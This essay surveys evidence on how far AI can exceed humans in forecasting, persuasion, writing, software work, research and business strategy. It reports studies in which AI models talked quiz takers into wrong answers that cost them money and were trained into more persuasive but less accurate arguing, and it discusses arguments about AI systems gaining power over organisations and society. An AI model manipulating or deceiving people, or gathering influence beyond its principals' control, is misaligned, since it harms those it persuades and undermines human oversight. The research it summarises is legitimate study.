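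Specialists don't generally do better than superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the two groups' 2022 forecasts on 38 questions about subjects including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, when the outcomes were known, the two groups had done about equally well overall. However, Alexander says experts have outperformed superforecasters on AI in the past, so the superforecasters must have had room to improve on that subject.

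## Can AI persuade and write better than the best humans?

An argument persuades only if it changes someone's mind, and much writing succeeds only if readers like it, whereas an election forecast is right or wrong whatever people think of it. The audience therefore partly limits performance in persuasion and writing, because nobody can win over a person who already agrees or one who stops reading.

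In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor follow their prediction about forecasting with one about persuasion. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. This prediction is quite narrow, and it could hold even if AI became far better than people at changing opinions on tax policy or selling things that buyers are glad to own.

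### Against debaters and fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders. Its four experiments included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a British policy on a 100-point scale, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a human or an AI system. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

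The human persuaders included members of the public, the winners of a four-round persuasion tournament, and debaters from the world championships. The experts could research their issues in advance and compete for bonuses of £1,000. In the first two experiments, AI moved people's ratings 13.9 points more than the control conversation did and 6.0 points more than the debaters did. The third experiment used 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. They moved ratings by 6.9 points, which was 5.9 points less than AI did.

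In the fourth experiment, each person received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6p and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3p. The claim that AI was more than three times as effective comes from the ratio of these increases. That ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p, but the 14.7p difference is well established (95% interval 11.3p to 18.1p).

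No individual human persuader did better than AI. People within each group also differed surprisingly little, typically by about 0.7 points from their group's average. The AI Futures Project extends its argument about long-tailed talent to persuasion, with Steve Jobs and Ronald Reagan as examples. AI did beat the experts, but the experiments show little sign of a long tail among people. If skill followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.7 points, the best of a million debaters would be only about 3.4 points above the average debater, still well behind AI. However, the debaters held only about 18 conversations each, too few to identify an exceptional one, and typed conversations with strangers may not test the kind of persuasion Reagan was known for.

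### Speed or better arguments?

AI wrote far more than its human rivals and replied almost immediately. To find out how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues slowed AI down to the debaters' pace and shortened its messages to about the length of theirs. They also gave some debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against AI, review their results and see what AI would have said at key moments.

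| Persuader | Words per message | Delay before each message | Points behind unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 seconds | 4.1 |
| AI at human pace and length | 55 | 92 seconds | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 second | 0 |

At the same pace and length, AI did no better than the coached debaters, so most of its advantage seems to come from how much it can write in the time rather than from choosing better arguments. The tie isn't conclusive, because the coached debaters had learned from AI, and the AI systems had been told to persuade with information, which suits long messages. A strategy designed for short messages might have done better.

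The number of factual claims seems to matter more for persuasion than the number of words. Unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, while the slowed version made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between groups. After adjusting for the number of claims, humans and AI did not clearly differ in persuasiveness. This is a correlation, so other things that vary with the number of claims may explain part of it.

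In the experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and the share of false claims had almost no correlation with whether people thought their partner had made things up. Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* quotes the psychologist Tom Stafford, who calls persuasion by facts good news for human reasonableness, but these results make it less reassuring.

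The human persuaders got no worse over a series of conversations, so the AI's tirelessness doesn't explain the result. Tirelessness would matter in a real campaign, where an AI system can talk to thousands of people at once and come back to them every week, but that increases the number of people reached rather than the effect of each conversation.

The rules of the experiment also limited the humans. To keep out AI-written text, the researchers disabled copying and pasting, and persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. Outside the experiment, a fundraiser could paste 300 words of prepared text in a few seconds. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction covers teams with simple tools, but nobody in the experiments had prepared text to paste or a colleague to look up facts.

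The advantage might also shrink in speech. The debaters sent about 34 words a minute, while people talk at about 150. An AI system on the phone can't usefully talk much faster than a person, because the listener has to follow it. We don't know whether people would then do as well as AI, since tone of voice and rapport could help either side.

### Is giving away £1 against your own interest?

AI persuaded people to act against their narrow financial interest by giving a bonus of up to £1 to charity, but many people want to help children and are pleased to have done so. Narayanan and Kapoor raised this objection before the experiment, so they did not change their standard in response to its result. They were discussing an earlier study in which AI persuaded people to give up a £20 bonus, a much larger sum, and pointed out that people often donate to charity voluntarily.

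The donations therefore don't refute the prediction, but the results do count against its assumption that human persuaders are already close to the limit. At changing opinions in text conversations, humans are far below the limit. Their slowness appears to account for most of the gap, though the essay argues that human slowness is irrelevant to most tasks. A defender could call slow typing a minor limitation, since the essay leaves open how much allowance to make for things like limited patience.

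A better test of self-interest comes from Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. They paid people for correct answers in a quiz with two options per question. On some questions, a persuader tried to talk the quiz takers into the wrong option, which would cost them money. The quiz takers knew the advice might be unhelpful and might come from an AI system.

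| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No persuader | 70.2% |
| Human arguing for the wrong answer | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet arguing for the wrong answer | 55.1% |

Claude did about twice as much damage as the human persuaders. But those persuaders were untrained people recruited online, though they earned more when they succeeded. The quiz takers also acted against their interest unknowingly, because they believed the wrong answer was right. The essay doesn't say whether deception counts toward its prediction, but excluding it would be odd, since many frauds work the same way.

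Researchers have not tested AI against trained persuaders when the people being persuaded stand to lose something they would badly miss. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) explain that causing participants real harm would be unethical, so researchers can't run such a test. Their experiments at Google DeepMind, with 10,101 participants, covered health, finance and public policy. They used small monetary commitments as a stand-in for harm, and compared AI with information cards instead of human persuaders. The results differed by topic and country, so even a good experiment on policy opinions might be little help in predicting whether AI can talk people into bad investments.

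Human fraudsters sometimes persuade a victim to hand over everything they own, and AI could not take more from that victim. AI could therefore outdo the best fraudsters only by deceiving a larger share of the people it targets or by reaching more people. It already has an obvious advantage in reach, but there is no good comparison of the shares of people that AI and skilled criminals deceive.

### Audiences that learn

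Claude's advantage in the quiz shrank as people gained experience with it. Its success rate was about 13 percentage points above the human persuaders' on the first question, but the lead fell by about one point per question, to roughly 4 points by the tenth. People became more resistant mainly when Claude argued for wrong answers. Some quiz takers stayed at least 80% confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, which suggests they realized it was misleading them. Afterwards they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Human persuaders became almost no less persuasive in the same situation, so Claude was then only about as persuasive as they were.

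This kind of resistance depends on the audience being able to spot a falsehood. Someone who knows the capital of Australia can catch a persuader lying about it, but few people can check 37 claims about housing policy during a chat. A general distrust of AI might help people resist persuasion without checking claims, but there is little sign of this so far, since labelling a message as AI-written hasn't been found to make it less persuasive.

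Most of the effect on opinions also wears off. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 of the people from the policy experiments for their views again, typically ten months after the conversation. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. AI's lead was still detectable but had shrunk to 1.5 points. When people from the donation experiment received another £1, those who had talked to AI did not give detectably more than the others. So the headroom above human experts is large on the day of a conversation but small by the following year. Repeated conversations might keep the effect going, but nobody has tested this.

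### How much further could persuasion go?

In 2024 there seemed to be little room for improvement. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, tested 720 political messages from 24 language models on 25,982 people. The results roughly followed a logarithmic law:

persuasiveness = a + b × log(model size)

Under this law, each tenfold increase in model size adds the same small amount of persuasiveness. The leading models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. Most of the larger models' advantage seemed to come from writing coherently and staying on topic, and a model that already does both every time can't gain more that way. The models' messages were about as persuasive as human ones, so a reader could easily have concluded that people and machines had reached the same limit.

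That limit applied to single written messages and to making models bigger. A year later, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examined conversations with 76,977 people. Additional training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Both had a larger effect than using a larger model or tailoring arguments to the individual. The methods that made AI more persuasive also made it less accurate.

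The newer results suggest that the next limit may be how much people will read. An increase from 12 claims to 37 came with a gain of about 4 points. If the logarithmic pattern continued, another 4 points would take about 114 claims. Unrestricted AI already wrote nearly 1,800 words in a typical six-message conversation, which takes about seven minutes to read at 240 words a minute. Three times as much text would take 22 minutes, longer than the whole conversation lasted, and many people would start to skim or leave well before then. Writing faster is therefore unlikely to help AI much more in text. Larger gains would have to come from choosing better arguments, where AI has not yet shown an advantage over coached experts.

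### Fiction that readers prefer

Readers and experts also judge the quality of most writing. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), Tuhin Chakrabarty and Paramveer Dhillon had 28 writers from creative writing programmes compete with AI models at imitating 50 acclaimed authors. Judges compared short passages without knowing who had written them. When the models worked only from instructions and examples, expert judges preferred the human passage 82.7% of the time. When the researchers trained a model on an author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI passage 62% of the time. Lay judges preferred AI in both cases.

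The choice of judges could therefore reverse the result. Ordinary readers preferred the AI's writing from the start, but trained writers judged it much worse than the human writing until the AI had the extra training.

The human reference was also a trained writer imitating the acclaimed author. The experiment didn't test whether the judges would prefer the AI passage to the author's own work, or whether the model could keep a reader interested for 300 pages. It shows that there was room above skilled writers at short imitations, but it doesn't show whether there is room above the best novelists.

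A 62% preference could mean that every expert found the AI passages slightly better but didn't choose them every time, or that 62% of the experts loved a style the rest disliked. If tastes differ that much, no single passage can please everyone, just as no single emotion label can match every reader's. A system that wrote a different version for each reader could do better than any one text.

### Professional documents

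OpenAI's GDPval, released in 2025, tests models on work such as legal briefs, engineering plans and nursing care plans, drawn from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks and did them themselves, taking about seven hours per task on average. Other experts in the same occupation then compared the human and AI work without knowing which was which. In the first results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 and, in March 2026, 83.0% for GPT-5.4.

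Because ties count, a model whose work was exactly as good as the professionals' could score 100%. Even a model that won every comparison outright might be only slightly better. If judges could see quality perfectly and marked it out of 100, an AI report worth 71 would always beat a human report worth 70, and so would one worth 99. Like any bounded score, the win rate can't rise past its maximum, so it would be 100% in both cases, even though the report worth 99 is far better.

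A handicap, as in Go, could measure how much better an AI writes than a professional. The professional might get a week instead of a day, or a team of colleagues, with the help increasing until judges preferred the human version half the time. The more help the professional needed, the larger the gap. Another measure could be how much more a client says they would pay for the better document.

The judges' own ability limits the measurement too. In GDPval, two experts who compared the same pair of documents agreed only 71% of the time. Leaving ties aside, suppose that one document is always truly better and each judge independently identifies it with probability *q*. Then

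agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

and 71% agreement means that *q* is about 82%. With judges like these, a system whose work was better every single time would win only about 82% of comparisons. The real limit is less rigid, because judges make fewer mistakes when the difference is obvious. A system that improved in ways they could easily see would push its win rate towards 100%, while one that improved in ways they couldn't see would stay where it was.

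When readers can't tell which of two documents is better, how much that matters depends on what the documents are for. If no reader can tell a thriller from a better one, it is just as good for most purposes. But a contract has to hold up in court, and an expert comparing two drafts today may prefer the one without a clause that would prevent a lawsuit in ten years, because the clause looks unnecessary. Asking more experts of the same kind wouldn't help if they all overlooked the same risk, so the only reliable way to measure how much room there is above expert performance would be to follow the contracts and see which ones failed.

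## Do gains on single steps carry over to whole jobs?

Writing a legal brief or a piece of code is usually one step in a longer job. A lawyer also has to find clients and win over judges, and a programmer has to get the code reviewed, released and used. If AI does one step far better or faster than people, the effect on the whole job depends on the other steps.

The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the basic argument in the 1960s, about computers that could speed up only part of a program. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, then

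overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Claude Mythos Preview made Anthropic's training code 52 times as fast. If half of a job sped up by that much, the whole job would become only about 1.96 times as fast.

| Share of the work that speeds up | Overall speed-up if that share is 52 times as fast | Overall speed-up if that share takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.96 | 2 |
| 90% | 8.5 | 10 |
| 99% | 34 | 100 |

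In the first row, the slow half of the job now takes 98% of the total time. Doubling the speed of the fast half again would make the whole job about 1% faster, while doubling the speed of the slow half would make it nearly twice as fast.

The whole job may be able to exceed the limit of 2, because Amdahl's law assumes that the slow half stays as it is. Only a bottleneck that no agent can speed up or avoid limits headroom. If the slow half is a person reading code, a different agent might read it faster, but if it is a clinical trial that has to follow patients for five years, every agent has to wait.

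The law also assumes that the amount of work at each step stays the same, but better work early on can reduce the work later. If a company's drug candidates each have a 1 in 10 chance of passing a trial, it needs ten trials on average to get one drug. If an AI system picks candidates with a 1 in 2 chance, it needs only two, even though each trial takes as long as before. Speeding up one step can also add work later, as when faster writing leaves more for someone else to check.

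### Marginal returns and weak links

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a general way to think about such limits in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He borrows the economists' idea of marginal returns, the extra output from adding a little more of one input. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains nothing by hiring more pilots. Amodei suggests asking in the same way how much extra intelligence helps with a task, and how soon. Factors that may limit the benefit include slow experiments, missing data, rules and habits that people won't change, and the laws of physics.

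Amodei finds it implausible that such limits would make better-than-human intelligence add very little, since he can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very clever people would solve much faster. But he expects decreasing marginal returns to make AI's help in building better AI matter less than people might imagine. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objects that Amodei seems to assume AI will stay only a bit smarter than the smartest humans for years. The commenter sees no argument for why progress would stop there.

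Economists have put the idea into equations. Michael Kremer's "O-ring" model of 1993 takes its name from the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In models of this kind, a product is only about as good as its weakest part, so improving the other parts brings little. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, apply this to software, where each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with more effort. If the previous stage produces *A* times as much and people put in the same effort as before, the next stage's output grows by the factor

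gain = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the percentage by which output initially rises when the previous stage delivers 1% more. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well one input can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is near zero, extra code is almost useless without extra review. When σ is above 1, enough code can make up for almost any lack of review.

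When σ is 0.5, the formula becomes Amdahl's law, with θ in place of *p*. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, which implies smaller gains. If θ is 0.5, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%. Under Amdahl's law the figures would be 33% and 100%. The model may understate the gains, because in it programmers can't use the time they save on writing code to review it.

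In the same model, if AI helps a reviewer work faster, or does the work and leaves a person to check it, the limit rises but remains. It disappears from that step only when nobody has to check the AI's work, and then the next step that needs a person becomes the limit. A small gain in reliability can therefore matter more than a large gain in speed if it lets people stop checking. Another way to remove a bottleneck is to replace the step with a faster one, such as using Lean to check a proof that would take mathematicians months to read.

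### From lines of code to downloads

Demirer and colleagues tested their model on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools, and compared how each pair's activity changed over the following months.

They estimated separate effects for three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone. The table adds these effects together.

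| Measure | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 times |

The gain shrinks at almost every step towards a finished product. Some of the drop can be explained without bottlenecks, since AI tends to write more lines of code than necessary for the same result. The number of releases may also understate the gain, because a release with ten new features counts the same as one with two. The last row covers only two generations of tools, because agents that work alone couldn't publish releases.

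A broader measure is whether anyone uses the software. Demirer and colleagues looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, quickly in some marketplaces and hardly at all in one. But total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen in any marketplace, and a growing share of new apps fail to attract even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find the good ones.

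Total use is a strange measure of headroom, however, because people have only so many hours to spend on their phones. If every developer's apps became twice as good, total use might barely change. But a single developer with much better apps than everyone else could still take a large share of the audience. One developer may therefore be able to increase the use of its own apps greatly, even if total use is already close to its limit.

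### A company that doubled its pull requests

GitHub data can't show what happens inside a company, where managers can reorganise the work around AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a medium-sized software company that did not limit spending on AI tools. In June 2025, its chief technology officer announced that engineers should double their merged pull requests within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

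By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. To estimate how much of this came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times what it would otherwise have been. Two stricter methods give an average gain of 14–18%, which isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level, though the researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

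The developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. But nobody measured how useful the extra code was.

Total pull requests grew 3.1 times, partly because there were more developers, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
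|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

If 3.1 times as many pull requests arrive and the share with a written human comment falls from 39% to 21%, people are commenting on about 1.7 times as many as before. That is only slightly more than the growth in the number of reviewers. Careful human review therefore hardly became faster, and the company handled the extra pull requests mostly by letting more of them skip it.

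Whether that removed the bottleneck depends on the quality of the code that people no longer read closely. Developers later reversed about the same share of changes as before, which is reassuring, but some faults take years to cause problems. He and his colleagues had no data on outages or on how hard the code will be to maintain.

Evidence from other projects is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public AI projects from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-written pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific accounts may have caused it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8% more rounds of review.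 At He and colleagues' company, AI-written code needed no extra rounds, but took about 20% longer to go from first human review to a decision.

### Research without a score

Code can be checked with tests, but in much research someone has to decide which question to pursue and when the evidence is good enough. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The answers weren't public, so the agents couldn't look them up. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of AI use, and extra computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results on the conference's scale of 1 to 6.

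The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Of the 11 collaborators Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed beforehand, 9 had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

The finished papers scored 2 and 1, both clear rejections. The agents began with ideas similar to the authors', but within ten hours they had dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents added caveats instead of changing the research. Both agents left more than half of their AI budget unspent. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had much the same problems.

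Amdahl's law assumes that the slow steps eventually get done, so it doesn't describe this failure well. An agent that does the engineering 50 times as fast and then draws a worthless conclusion has not done the job 1.96 times as fast. But a researcher who makes the decisions and leaves the engineering to agents could get that speed-up.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders had already answered the same questions in their own way, and they knew that AI had written the papers. Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that AI will far surpass people at many real-world tasks, are both on the team. The comparison also puts the agents at a disadvantage, since the human authors had spent months on their papers. It shows that the agents' papers fell short of a good conference paper, but not that a person would have done better in six days.

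AI judgement looked better on Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark, where the best model reached the human expert's score with less computing time. But each problem in that benchmark has a score to improve, and the change in score shows whether the model's last decision was good. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had no such score, and didn't make good use of the criticism they got instead.

### The pace of a whole AI company

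AI companies can measure how fast their models improve, which is a broader outcome than a single paper. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) reported that the model was "far from substituting" for the company's researchers and engineers. Anthropic's internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of development that the company could attribute to AI.

Six weeks later METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved on a combined index of benchmarks at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Faster growth in computing power for training wasn't the cause, and METR attributed most of the acceleration as of October 2026 to AI.

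The two reports don't necessarily conflict. If AI caused just over half of the extra progress, it raised the pace to about 1.5 times the old rate. If AI caused all of the extra progress, it raised the pace to 1.9 times the old rate. Both figures are below the doubling that Anthropic was looking for. The reports also cover different models. The system card assesses Claude Opus 5.5, while The Indian Express reports that the gains METR describes came from unreleased internal models, the latest of which finished training in September or October.

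Staff who used the most capable internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as without AI. If that were true and Amdahl's law applied, a pace of 1.9 would mean that about 52% of what drives progress had become 12 times as fast, while the rest, such as the time that experiments take to run, hadn't changed. The comparison is rough because the 1.9 is an average over a year and the 12 describes the end of it.

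The simpler explanation is that people overestimate how much AI helps them. In November 2025, heavy users at Anthropic reported a median 2x gain from Claude Opus 4.5, and an observer quoted in *wunan's shortform* suspected even this was inflated. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress, but bottlenecks could still slow it.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted a lot of the report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who agrees with many of the conclusions. He writes that AI is speeding up research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much", and that Anthropic will publish its own analysis.

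### Why the gains shrink

There are at least three possible reasons why large gains on single steps become small gains on whole jobs. The whole job may leave little room to improve on human performance, AI may still be worse than people at some of the steps, or organisations may not yet have adapted to AI. These explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | If the models improve | If the models stay the same |
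|---|---|---|
| Little headroom in the whole job | Results level off | Results level off |
| AI is weak at some steps | Results jump when AI masters a weak step | Results hardly change |
| Organisations haven't adapted | Results lag behind the models | Results keep improving as organisations change |

Kirgis and colleagues' study is the clearest case of weak performance on single steps holding back a whole job. The agents controlled the entire project, so a slow organisation can't explain the result. A lack of room above human performance can't explain it either, because the agents did worse than the human authors.

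Demirer and colleagues' data also suggest that the gains come mainly from better models rather than practice. They looked at developers who had adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, within three weeks of its release. The effect on commits fell at first, stayed steady for months, then rose sharply after Claude Opus 4.5 came out. Developers who had adopted autocomplete in 2022, when the underlying model didn't change, showed no such rise. If practice were the main cause, both groups should have improved steadily. But the data include only a few weeks with Opus 4.5, and they show more commits rather than more finished software.

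He and colleagues found a pattern closer to slow adaptation. A developer's output was 1.51 times the earlier level after three months with AI and 1.99 times after nine, and the developers who used AI most gained the most. They compare this with office computers, which raised productivity only after companies had spent years reorganising their work. But the models were also improving during those months. When He and colleagues tested for a jump after each new model, an invented release date in August 2025 gave as large an effect as the real ones, so the data can't separate the effect of better models from that of more practice.

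The gain also depended heavily on the age of the code. AI raised output by 44% in projects begun since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The company may not yet have made its old code easy for AI to work with, or AI may be worse at understanding old code.

The flat use of new apps is the best evidence here for little headroom, but it concerns the market as a whole. The evidence from Anthropic suggests more headroom. If METR is right that people with AI are developing models nearly twice as fast as before, the earlier pace was well below what was possible.

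To show that a whole job has little headroom, someone would need a case where AI does every step at least as well as people, the organisation has adapted, and the results still level off. None of these studies comes close. It is easier to test whether AI is weak at particular steps. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their experiment on more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. If those models produce papers that the original authors would accept, given the same time and money, the obstacle in the first two cases was the agents' judgement.

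## Do business strategy and politics leave room above humans?

People who try to make a company profitable or gain political influence depend heavily on workers, customers, allies and technology from earlier generations.

Grace illustrates this with two imaginary people. Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, may struggle all day to get a pot of water. Bob, an American of average ability today, can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from knowledge that people have shared and saved up, and from living among millions of people who cooperate through banks and the internet. It also depends on his position, since an employee or a president can do things that an outcast can't. Someone twice as clever as everyone else could buy a larger share of the technology that everyone uses, but wouldn't have technology twice as good.

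An AI system might not get even that, because its owner may keep whatever it earns, and people may not let it vote, own property or sign contracts. These rules limit the influence it can openly gain, but unlike physical limits, they can change. Grace also thinks AI systems will probably be better than people at absorbing society's knowledge and at coordinating. If so, the sources of human power she describes may end up favouring AI.

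She also doubts that intelligence gives individuals much power. By very rough estimates, people with an IQ of 130 earn only $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ, and elected representatives are only somewhat smarter than the people they represent. But both comparisons are between humans, so they are a poor guide to what a system far outside the human range could do.

### A human chief executive with AI engineers

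Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), imagine two competing companies. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, while AI runs the other entirely. They expect the second company to have little or no advantage.

They call a goal short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits, as with a bridge design or a piece of software. A company's ten-year strategy is long-term, because nobody can judge it with confidence until the company has tried it. They expect AI to become far better than people at short-term work, but a human chief executive can use AI for that work too. An AI-run company can then get ahead only through better long-term strategy, where they think superior information processing helps much less.

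A simple model shows why. Suppose a company's lead over its rivals shrinks by 10% a month on average, while unpredictable events keep creating new leads. An analyst who knows today's lead exactly can explain this share of the variation in the lead *h* months from now:

share explained = 0.9^(2h)

The table compares this analyst with one whose knowledge explains half as much.

| Months ahead | Perfect knowledge | Half as much | Difference |
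|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 40.5% | 40.5 points |
| 6 | 28% | 14% | 14 points |
| 12 | 8% | 4% | 4 points |
| 24 | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.3 points |

The first analyst is still twice as good after two years, but by then there is almost nothing left to predict.

But a company can win in the long run without seeing far ahead. If it starts the same size as a rival and gains 1% on it every month by making slightly better decisions, it will be 3.3 times as large as the rival after ten years. Barak and Edelman could reply that the human-led company would also use AI for its monthly decisions. The two companies might then do equally well, but mainly because AI was making most of the decisions in both.

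Barak and Edelman also doubt that a board would trust a strategy that only an AI understood. A chess program may sacrifice its queen because it has an answer to every possible reply, and there may be no shorter explanation. Barak and Edelman think the world is too unpredictable for plans like that to work. If people can follow the reasons for a plan, an AI adviser can explain it to a human chief executive. A commenter on the essay objected that AI would need only one plan beyond human understanding that gave it a large advantage.

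Human-led companies might also lose any advantage over AI-run ones, as human-led chess teams seem to have lost theirs over programs alone. Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote that teams of a person and a program consistently beat programs alone in the 1990s and 2000s. They know of no major tournament for such teams since chess programs improved sharply in the late 2010s, presumably because the person would no longer add anything.

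Barak and Edelman's evidence from business comes from the Swedish army's entrance examinations. Men who went on to run companies with at least 250 employees had scored 0.85 standard deviations above average, while future doctors had scored about 1.2 above. Yet the executives earned three times as much as the doctors. If quick information processing were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above average.

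The comparison is weaker than it looks, because medical schools, unlike most company boards, select people by their academic results. The executives' scores also rise with the size of the company, starting at 0.4 standard deviations above average for companies with 10 to 24 employees, so this kind of ability may be of some use to a chief executive. The scores can't show how well a company would do under someone far cleverer than any candidate it has had.

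### Is AI a rival or a tool?

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the discussion should be about power, the ability to modify one's environment, rather than intelligence. They say intelligence is poorly defined and can't be measured on a single scale, especially across species. People today are biologically much like their distant ancestors but far more powerful, because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is one of those tools, so Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI could be more intelligent than people acting with its help.

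The AI Futures Project answers the second objection with a 2017 parody that uses the same kind of reasoning to argue that no machine can be larger than a human. A jumbo jet is certainly larger than a person, even though it may be unclear whether a snake 12 metres long and 15 centimetres wide is. Similarly, Mozart was certainly cleverer than a tree shrew, even though people may never agree on whether he was cleverer than Einstein.

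This is a good answer to the problem of definition, but it doesn't settle the comparison with people who use AI. Another of the parody's jokes is that a person standing on a train is larger than the train. Counted together, the two are larger, but only slightly. Similarly, people who can hand any decision to a reliable AI system need never do much worse than the system alone. If the system supplies nearly all of the ability, Narayanan and Kapoor could be right that it has no great lead over people who use it, even though there is enormous room above what people could do without it.

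AI may be better suited to running an organisation than comparisons between one AI and one person suggest. A company can run as many copies of an AI system as it can pay for, which it can't do with its best manager. Roughly 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, about as many hours in total as 440 people work in a year. Copies start with the same knowledge and can exchange messages much faster than people can hold meetings, but they still have to wait for steps that only a person or an experiment can complete.

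Grace points out that corporations already far exceed any individual's abilities and pursue their own goals, but that other people and organisations mostly keep them under control. Critics of her essay reply that a corporation contains only a small part of humanity, and that its members don't fully share its goals and struggle to coordinate. AI systems might grow much further before running into these problems.

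Human organisations may also be far from the best possible strategy, because hardly anyone has been able to compare an organisation's strategy with the optimum. Competition removes companies that do worse than their rivals, but a company with a poor strategy can survive if its rivals' are equally poor. Go professionals had competed for centuries and still underestimated how far they were from perfect play.

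It is less clear how AI would find a better strategy. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, took only hours to become better at chess than any human by playing against itself, but nobody can replay a country's economy. Narayanan and Kapoor expect learning from experiments on people and organisations to remain slow because such experiments can harm society. They add that much of an organisation's knowledge isn't written down, and that self-driving cars have needed more than two decades of trial and improvement.

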